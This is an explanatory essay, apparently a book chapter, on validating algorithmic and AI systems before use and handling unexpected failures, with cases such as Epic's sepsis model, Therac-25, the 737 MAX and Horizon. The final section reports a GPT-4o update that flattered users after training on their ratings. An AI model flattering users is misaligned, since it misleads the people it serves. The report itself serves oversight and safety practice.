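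Few decisions have every citizen judging the result, so other courts have set a lower standard. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to identify people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. Applying the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, the court asked whether the law behind SyRI struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and intruding on people's lives. The government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. Without them, the court could not verify how the system worked or whether it discriminated against people in the poor districts where officials used it. The court ruled that the law was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion, and the government did not appeal.

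In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what a person must be told about an automated decision. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the credit agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which will weigh the agency's interests against the customer's.

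This test works fairly well for opaque models, because a company can find out how changing an input affects the output without understanding what happens in between. It would not have helped much with the liver score. A patient who learned that being 65 would raise her priority would still not know that the cause was a five-year limit, or that someone could have chosen ten years instead.

The order that a federal court in Minnesota made against UnitedHealth in March 2026 relied on the ordinary rules for sharing evidence before trial, not on a right to an explanation. American courts generally make a party hand over documents if they are relevant to a claim or defence and the burden is in proportion to the needs of the case. The patients' families claimed that the insurer had broken its promise that medical staff would decide what care to cover, so how staff had used the program was relevant.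 The court ordered the insurer to produce its policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents about its internal AI review board, but did not make it publish its source code. These documents can show whether managers punished staff who departed from the program's predictions, which an explanation of the algorithm would not reveal. But the families had to sue to get them, and the order came more than two years after they filed the case in November 2023.

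## What should be checked before a system is given important decisions?

The families who sued UnitedHealth needed a court order to find out how its staff had used nH Predict. A buyer can ask for the same kind of information before signing a contract, while the seller still has a reason to provide it. Bank supervisors, safety engineers and medical regulators have worked out what to ask for, and their rules can be combined into a seven-step procedure. A hospital buying a sepsis alert is a good test case, because hundreds of American hospitals bought one before anyone independent had checked it.

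### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It is hard to recognise early, and patients do better when treatment starts quickly. A sepsis alert scores each patient's risk from their electronic record every few minutes and warns staff when the score passes a threshold.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's documents gave it an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

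The first independent test had a much worse result. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7 per cent. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, it raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays and caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases. Flagging the same number of stays at random would have caught about 18 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

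Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. A later study used only data from before any tests or treatment. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss on that data.

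Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it and that Michigan's threshold was low, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The low threshold does not explain the result, because the AUC covers every threshold. A higher one would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. Epic's model did better at some other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside studies, so a buyer could not have known from the sales documents which result to expect.

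### Where the steps come from

American bank supervisors have the longest experience of asking institutions to check models they may not fully understand. In 2011 they issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which influenced how banks test the models they use for lending and measuring risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it in April 2026. The new version keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", in which experts who did not build the model examine it critically. These experts need enough knowledge to find the model's faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

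The guidance advises banks to start by stating a model's purpose, and normally to validate the model before using it. These principles also apply when a vendor keeps its code secret. If a model's theory is hard to assess, a bank can compare the model with others instead.

The revised guidance is a useful source of questions, but it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which are among the most opaque systems a bank might buy. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the regulator of America's national banks, promises a request for information about them.

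Safety engineers use a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "adding this alert on adult wards will not delay anyone's treatment". The writer breaks this into smaller claims, for example that the alert works on patients who have just arrived and that nurses will still screen patients when the software is down. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, so a reader can see which claims lack it. Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) write safety cases for the software they put into use, under a standard called DCB0160.

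The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a committee of American experts, argues that manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use. At present, people often presume that a system works until it fails. The report also suggests review boards like those that approve experiments on human subjects. It doesn't say how much evidence should be enough, so a buyer still has to decide that for each step.

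| Step | Evidence that passes | What should stop the purchase or release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision and the worst harm | A written statement of who acts on each output, what they do, and whether they can undo a mistake | Nobody knows what staff will do differently, or one error could kill and no other safeguard would catch it |
| 2. Compare with present practice and a simpler model | The system beats both on the same cases, by a margin the buyer set beforehand | The simpler model does about as well, or nobody has measured present practice |
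| 3. Establish what testers may see | A list of inputs, the source of the training data, the definition of success, and permission to test and publish | The seller forbids independent testing |
| 4. Validate externally | The system meets the buyer's standard on the buyer's own past cases | It falls short, or too many cases get no usable output |
| 5. Run a silent trial | Results on live cases are close to those on past ones, and experts have checked a sample | Results fall and nobody can find and repair the cause |
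| 6. Release in stages | Each stage meets its target before the next begins | Staff ignore the outputs, harm rises, or the seller changes the system without a test |
| 7. Fix the fallback, the stopping rule and the person who can invoke it | A fallback that staff have rehearsed, a rule with numbers in it, and a named person on every shift | Nobody on duty has the authority to switch the system off |

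The seventh step comes last because it depends on the results of the earlier ones, but the hospital has to complete it before the first stage of release.

### What is the alert for?

Suppose a hospital treats 400 patients with sepsis a year and wants its sepsis alert to send a nurse to examine each flagged patient within 15 minutes. This is a much smaller decision than starting antibiotics, because a needless examination wastes a few minutes and the nurse can correct the mistake on the spot.

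The worst harm is that a patient dies because staff assumed that no alert meant the patient was well. This can't be undone, but the hospital can make it less likely by keeping its present screening. If the hospital dropped the screening to save money, the alert would be the only safeguard and would need much stronger evidence, since *n* cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. The same software can therefore pass this step in a hospital that keeps its screening and fail in one that drops it.

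The hospital must also decide what counts as sepsis, which is partly a value judgement. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC of Epic's newer model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that chooses its definition after seeing such results will be tempted to choose the one that makes the model look best.

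### Is it better than what the hospital does now?

An alert is useful only if it finds patients whom staff would otherwise have found later or not at all. Of the 2,552 Michigan patients with sepsis, Epic's first model flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays in total, so staff would have had to follow up about 38 flagged patients to find one of these. An AUC does not measure this, because it counts patients whom doctors are already treating the same as patients they have missed.

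The hospital should therefore use its own records to find out how soon its staff recognise sepsis now, then count the patients the alert would have flagged usefully earlier. If it has never measured this, it should do so before talking to a seller.

The simpler alternative might be a score that a nurse can work out from temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. To compare the two fairly, the hospital should set both to raise the same number of alerts and see which catches more cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, say that Epic's second model outperforms several such scores, but they cite earlier research and did not test the scores on their own patients. A buyer would still need that side-by-side test, because a complicated model may have little or no advantage over a short list of rules,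 as Rudin found with predictions of arrest.

### What may the testers see?

Reading the list of a system's inputs takes an afternoon and can reveal a fault that would take months to find by testing. Epic's first model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor reading the list would have asked at once how the model could give early warning if it relied on a treatment that starts after someone suspects infection.

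Epic disputes the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and that customers could read about the model's training and accuracy. But documents that only customers can read do not help a hospital that is still deciding whether to become a customer, and outside researchers cannot correct them.

The hospital should ask for the model's inputs, the places and dates of its training data, its definition of sepsis and its results at each earlier site. The contract should let the hospital run the model on past patients and publish what it finds, and require the seller to give notice of every update. Testing matters more than access to the source code. The hospital can buy a model whose code is secret if the seller allows thorough testing, but it should not buy one it is banned from testing, however well documented the model is.

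The editorial that accompanied the 2021 study warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models themselves. Epic's first model was a regression formula, and its second is a more complex model that combines many decision trees. Several hospital systems have still validated the second model, because they could compare its scores with what happened to patients.

### External validation

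Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022. It trained the new version on a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital fine-tune it on local records. In 2026 Wong and colleagues reported that, across 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, the new model beat the first at every site. It still worked fairly well when they counted only the scores that came before clinicians suspected sepsis.

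To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it could score. It couldn't score every case because it gives no reliable result in the first hour unless a blood count is available. The last column of the table below therefore shows 60 per cent multiplied by the share of cases with a usable score.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score | Share of all sepsis cases flagged |
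|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

If the hospital decides in advance that the alert must flag at least half of its sepsis cases, and that at least one in eight flagged patients must have sepsis, then Oregon and Emory pass. Michigan and MetroHealth fail, although MetroHealth has the highest AUC of the four. Both could catch more cases by lowering their alert thresholds, but this would cause more false alarms. Patients who are septic within an hour of arrival may be so obviously ill that they need no alert. That would be a reason to judge the model only on the other patients, and the hospital should decide whether to do so before it sees the figures.

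The thresholds show why it is risky to copy another hospital's settings. A Michigan doctor who used Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many patients with scores between 14 and 37. All four systems had also fine-tuned the model, so the results may not hold for a hospital that does not fine-tune it. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that systems in general should be evaluated locally. London's earlier argument for relying on well-tested systems depends on such evaluation.

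The model was already in use during the study, so an alert might have led a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis relies on, which could have made the alert appear correct. Better statistics could not remove this weakness. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the change of model, which makes a large effect less likely. A hospital can avoid the problem by testing the model before staff see any alerts.

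### The silent trial

A silent trial, in which staff do not see the system's outputs, can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at a Toronto children's hospital that used ultrasound images to predict which babies with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out cases from its original data but fell to 0.50 on live patients, when it classified every kidney as obstructed.

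The team first suspected that differences between the patients were the cause, since the new patients were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining, it reached about 0.91 on a second group of live patients. A doctor might have noticed little difference between the two sets of images. No family was harmed while the engineers searched for the cause.

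Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of Epic's second model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts, before deciding whether to use it. The AUC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis they had trained it on, within the range found at the four systems where staff could see the alerts. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms, the model flagged 21 per cent of encounters and caught 82 per cent of the sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

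The researchers also checked whether the model could detect sepsis before clinicians suspected it, and concluded that its performance did not drop significantly. That is a generous reading, because the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Another measure improved, so the evidence is mixed, but a hospital buying the model for early warnings should want to know more about this result.

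The length of a silent trial depends on how many sepsis cases the hospital sees. If the alert catches about 80 per cent of cases, the hospital needs around 246 cases to estimate that figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. At 400 cases a year, this takes a little over seven months. An estimate to within 10 points needs 61 cases, or about two months. During the trial, doctors should read the notes of a sample of patients, including some the alert did not flag, to check that the recorded diagnosis is right.

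A silent trial cannot show how staff will respond to alerts. Staff might start to ignore the alerts or stop looking for sepsis themselves, and the hospital can learn this only by letting them use the system.

### Release in stages

The hospital could begin with the emergency department. In the Massachusetts trial, the AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The first stage might last two months, with a nurse confirming each alert before anyone starts treatment. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* similarly recommends that pathology laboratories introduce AI agents through a pilot with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a fallback that staff have tested.

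If the hospital turns the alert on ward by ward in a random order, the wards still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Hospitals can run randomised trials during ordinary care. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported one that tested a sepsis warning in an emergency department, and found that patients received antibiotics sooner when the warning was shown to staff.

Updates need their own rule because a seller can change the software after it has passed every test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers agree on some changes with it in advance. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues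 guidance on predetermined change control plan*). It can then make the changes covered by the plan without applying again each time, although other changes may still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

A hospital can write the same terms into its contract. Retraining the model on the hospital's newest records might need only a new validation, while adding an input or switching to a new type of model would need another silent trial. The hospital can also run the old version alongside the new one for comparison. When the four health systems switched to Epic's second model, they kept the first one running silently.

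Testing both versions silently was not possible because staff already depended on the alerts for patient care. This is a strong practical reason to test early, because once staff rely on a system, removing it to find out whether it works may be dangerous.

### Who can switch it off?

When a sepsis alert is unavailable, nurses have to fall back on the screening they did before the hospital adopted it. They can do that only if they still know how, so the hospital should rehearse a shift without the alert every few months.

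A stopping rule needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the silent trial found that one in five flagged patients had sepsis. The hospital might suspend the alert if fewer than 10 of the last 100 flagged patients had it. If the true rate is still one in five, the chance of this in any particular 100 patients is about 0.2 per cent, so the rule will seldom stop a working system. If the rate has fallen to one in 20, perhaps because a laboratory has changed how it reports results, the chance is about 97 per cent. The rule would not detect a rise in missed cases, so the hospital also needs to review every sepsis death in which no alert sounded. Responding to failures includes reporting these cases outside the hospital.

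Someone also needs to be able to apply the rule at any hour without asking the seller or a committee. That person should meet the bank supervisors' three conditions of knowledge, independence and standing, and should not be the manager who championed the purchase.

Without such arrangements, a poor system can stay in use for years. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first model. Some may have tested it locally and found that it worked. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in hospitals, found many calls for clear ownership and for plans to retire models, but little evidence of how hospitals monitor or retire them.

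### What the law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act will make parts of this procedure compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in credit, social benefits, policing and the courts. Legiscope's *EU AI Act effective dates* lists the duties of the companies that provide these systems. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and give users enough information. They must design the system so that people can oversee it and so that it meets standards of accuracy, robustness and security. They must also assess whether the system conforms to the Act, register it, and monitor it after sale.

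These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments came into force in July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as credit and justice | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

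A sepsis alert that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from a think tank on privacy and technology, notes that the European Commission still has to adopt further rules for AI in products, so the details may change. European hospitals that buy an alert before that date must rely on existing medical device law and their own contracts for most of this protection.

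In the United States, a company may need FDA clearance to sell software that warns of sepsis. CITI Program, a training organisation, reports that the agency's January 2026 guidance lists sepsis alerts among the software functions the agency treats as medical devices. National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically made software for urgent decisions a device, so it is now less clear which software counts as one. A buyer should ask whether the alert has clearance and, if not, why the seller thinks it doesn't need it.

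FDA clearance does not establish that patients will benefit from a device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched for evidence about every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some devices, such as those that only sharpen an image, may not need such a trial. But a hospital that treats clearance as a substitute for steps 2 to 5 will usually be using a device whose effect on patient outcomes nobody has tested.

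### Do checklists become ritual?

Institutions may fill in the forms without examining the system, as has happened with safety cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway, so they treated the document as a formality.

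The same could happen to silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was wrong with the patients. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the researchers say that some trials used measures with no clinical value. They want silent trials to become mandatory, but that alone would not make the trials better.

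The danger is greatest when a check only requires someone to confirm that a task was done. Anyone who can find a report can answer yes to "Has the system been validated?" "Did it flag half of our sepsis cases?" is harder to answer without looking at the data, especially if the hospital set that figure before the test and an independent person checks the result. The chest X-ray service in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* ran its AI system silently first, then used the findings to prepare its safety case. This order was reasonable because the safety case had to fit the evidence.

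An institution can also count how often its reviews have stopped a purchase. If one system in ten has a fault serious enough to justify refusal, the chance that 50 systems in a row are all free of such faults is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. A committee that has approved all 50 is probably missing faults, unless someone else removes the bad systems before they reach it.

### Does delay cost lives?

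The objection that testing delays the use of a helpful system is more serious in medicine than in most fields. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4 per cent rise in mortality. If an alert would lead to earlier treatment, then during every month of testing some patients are treated later than they could have been.

Suppose 10 per cent of the example hospital's 400 sepsis patients die each year, and the alert would bring treatment forward by two hours for 80 of them. About eight of those 80 would die without the alert. If the association between delayed treatment and death is causal, treating them two hours earlier would prevent about 8 per cent of those deaths, or 0.64 a year. On this rough calculation, a two-month silent trial would result in about 0.1 additional deaths on average, and a seven-month trial just under 0.4.

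The harm from a delay is small at one hospital but adds up across a country. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using its second model by August 2025. If each resembled this hospital, a two-month delay at all of them would lead to nearly 80 more deaths. Hospitals therefore have good reason to keep trials short, run them during staff training, and share results with similar hospitals.

But the calculation assumes that the alert works, which was doubtful for Epic's first model at Michigan. There is little evidence that its alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues found one study suggesting better outcomes, in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after a hospital introduced the model. The study compared patients before and after the change and identified them from billing codes. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen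 even if nobody's treatment had improved. An alert that doesn't help also takes nurses' time away from the patients who need it.

The case for moving faster is strongest when the hospital has measured its present practice and found it very poor, for example because nobody screens for sepsis at night. The Federal Reserve's guidance lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before validation is complete if the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limitations, restricts its use, or monitors it more closely. A hospital could do the same by shortening the silent trial to two months and turning the alert on only at night, with a nurse confirming every alert and the stopping rule already in force. It should still run the check on its own past records, which delays treatment by a few days at most.

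## What should be done when a system fails in a way nobody expected?

A hospital that follows all seven steps can still have an unanticipated failure, a kind that the people responsible had not listed or tested for. Someone then has to decide what the failure means while knowing very little about it. In three well-documented cases, the people in charge explained away the first failures, and many more people were harmed.

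### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it used an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment and placed a target and a filter between the beam and the patient. If the strong beam came on without them in place, it could burn through the body. The machine relied mostly on software to prevent this.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses from a radiation therapy machine between June 1985 and January 1987. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. The physicist asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited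 (AECL), whether the machine could deliver the electron beam without spreading it out. Three days later, AECL's engineers replied that it could not.

Seven weeks after the first accident, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received a similar overdose while the display read "no dose". AECL could not reproduce the fault, but it suspected a switch and changed the design. Although it told the FDA that it could only suspect the cause, it told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times.

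In December 1985, a patient at another hospital, in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns. The staff doubted that the machine was to blame, partly because of that claimed improvement. AECL sent them two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. In March 1986, AECL also told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, that it knew of no overdoses. Engineers checked the Tyler machine for electrical faults and found none, and the hospital put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The first Tyler patient also died.

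AECL was in the best position to act, because each hospital saw only its own accident. But it had no procedure for following up reports of suspected accidents, and its engineers were looking for the wrong kind of cause. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the early investigations looked only at the hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors and, without justification, put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

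### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Soon after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew that the aircraft's stabilising software had responded to a faulty sensor. On 7 November it issued an order reminding pilots how to respond. It then estimated how many more aircraft would crash if Boeing did not change the software, finishing the analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

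The estimate, which the House Transportation Committee made public a year later, was more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to correct the software by July 2019. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

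The FAA's own figures make its decision look less reckless than the total of fifteen crashes does. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft would fly roughly 200 aircraft-years in the seven months until the expected repair, so the chance of another crash before then was about 2 per cent. The true figure might be higher, because the fleet would take years to reach 4,800 and the fifteen crashes would therefore be spread over fewer aircraft-years.

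But the estimate depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when the software misfired. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would rise to about 20 per cent. Boeing had evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about this test.

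The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, and Boeing could have advised airlines to stop flying it. Boeing also had a financial reason not to question whether pilots could cope. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots trained on the previous model could not switch freely between that model and the new one, which could have cost it nearly $400 million in total. In December 2018 Boeing reviewed its own work on the software, listed several failures it had never analysed, and concluded that it had broken no rules. The FAA agreed with that conclusion early in 2019.

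### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu built for Britain's Post Office. From 1999 it recorded sales at thousands of branches, many run by self-employed sub-postmasters who had to make up any missing money. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors wrongly charged more than 900 sub-postmasters, many with theft or false accounting, according to BCS (2025), the professional body for computing in Britain. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

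The Post Office had early warnings. In 2003 an independent expert examined Horizon for a court case between the Post Office and a Lancashire sub-postmaster, and concluded that the system was defective. The Post Office settled the case and kept prosecuting. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that a number of employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make such errors. According to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, they still treated its data as always accurate in prosecutions.

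The law made this easier. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer worked unless someone produced evidence otherwise. The presumption saves time when nobody has reason to doubt the record, as with most shop tills. But sub-postmasters had to find evidence of faults in a system whose technical records belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. Many also testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble, so they did not know that other people had the evidence they needed.

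Post Office managers and Fujitsu engineers could have told the courts about the bugs. Doing so would have cast doubt on earlier convictions and on the accounts of every branch, and each new case made the problem harder to admit. The Post Office's chair has since accepted that the organisation did not listen to sub-postmasters. The legal presumption that computers work correctly was still in place when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in 2025.

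### Why organisations explain failures away

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, identifies six organisational causes that recur in disasters. The examples in this table come from their paper and the cases above.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | AECL left software errors out of its safety analysis |
| Incentives | Boeing would have owed Southwest money if pilots had needed more training |
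| Constant rush | The US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which later sank |
| Unwelcome bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's staff found a dangerous exposure to interest rates, and the bank changed the assumptions in its model |
| Treating safe parts as proof of a safe system | Boeing cited the success of similar software in a military aircraft |
| Pushing responsibility onto operators | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her |

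Kroll and colleagues chose cases that had already ended badly, so their list cannot show how often a rushed or profit-driven organisation avoids disaster. The list is more useful for judging remedies. Encouraging staff to speak up would not have been enough at NASA, where engineers warned that the Challenger shuttle was unsafe to launch in the cold and managers overruled them. Appointing a devil's advocate may not help either, since experiments have found that one has little effect when colleagues know the person is only playing a role. Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will stop a launch, so that people don't have to win the argument each time.

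### A response, in order

The people responsible should limit the harm first, even before they know the cause. After the first Tyler accident, the hospital instead used the machine on other patients for the rest of the day. Those responsible should also warn everyone else who uses the system and tell them what happened. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL wrote to American hospitals telling them to check the position of one part, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

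Next they should **preserve the records**, since restarting or repairing the system may destroy them. In Marietta, the hospital had switched off the printout of treatment data. By the time staff in Yakima began to suspect the machine, they had thrown away the trays that shaped the beam. With an AI system, investigators need the input, the output, the exact version of the model, its instructions and a log of its actions. They also need to know why people made the decisions that shaped the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that programming tools save every version of the code automatically, but that teams rarely record the reasons for a change as carefully.

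Investigators can then try to **reproduce the failure**. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. She had entered X-ray mode by mistake and corrected it to electrons. They eventually found that the overdose occurred only if she made the correction quickly, as an experienced operator would. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the correction had to be quick.

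Failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that it does not exist. If a fault appears once in 1,000 attempts, investigators who try 100 times have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so investigators may have to give a model the same input many times.

Once investigators can reproduce one failure, they should **look for others of the same kind**. A physicist in Chicago found the Therac-25's bug in an older machine, the Therac-20. That machine blew fuses whenever new students arrived and made unusual typing mistakes, but nobody was hurt because its hardware stopped the beam. As a temporary remedy for the Therac-25, AECL had hospitals disable the key that operators used to go back and correct an entry. In January 1987 a different bug, unrelated to that key, caused the machine to give another patient in Yakima a fatal overdose.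 AECL had prevented one cause of the accident, but software could still turn on the beam when the equipment was in the wrong position. Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing individual bugs is not the way to make a system safe.

The next task is to **find the assumption that was wrong**. The FAA assumed that pilots would respond correctly, and the Post Office assumed that a shortfall on the screen meant missing money. It is not enough to show that a program followed its specification because, as Leveson and Turner observe, most accidents involving computers come from errors in the requirements, such as conditions that nobody thought to include. People can also keep a wrong assumption after an accident has exposed it. Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that many people still believed software did not fail, and that designers often replaced hardware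 safeguards with it.

The people responsible can then **choose between repair, restriction and withdrawal**. A repair may be enough if they have confirmed the cause and another failure would do little harm. They can restrict the system to uses that they know the fault cannot affect. If they can do neither and the next failure could kill someone, they should withdraw it. The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 but did not advise hospitals to stop routine treatment until February 1987, after the last overdose.

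Finally, they should **set conditions for return**, which must test the actual cause. The Tyler machine went back into service because it had passed electrical tests, which were irrelevant to the cause. The 737 MAX returned after 20 months on the ground, with software that compares two sensors and with simulator training for pilots. A replacement system needs conditions too. Fujitsu supplied new versions of Horizon in 2010 and 2017. The chairman of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had assumed that the latest version was much more robust, but wrote in 2025 that this assumption might not be fully justified.

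### Flattery and school buses

OpenAI handled the early steps of this procedure fairly well in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. Within about three days, it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version. It could act quickly because it still had a version that worked and because users could see the problem in almost any conversation. A fault that made the model slightly worse at recognising a medical emergency would have been much harder to notice.

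OpenAI wrongly assumed that it had enough evidence to release the update because it had scored well in tests and users in a trial had seemed to like it, even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI later explained that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores were good. Kroll and colleagues recommend this kind of advance agreement, although OpenAI's managers still decide when a concern is serious enough.

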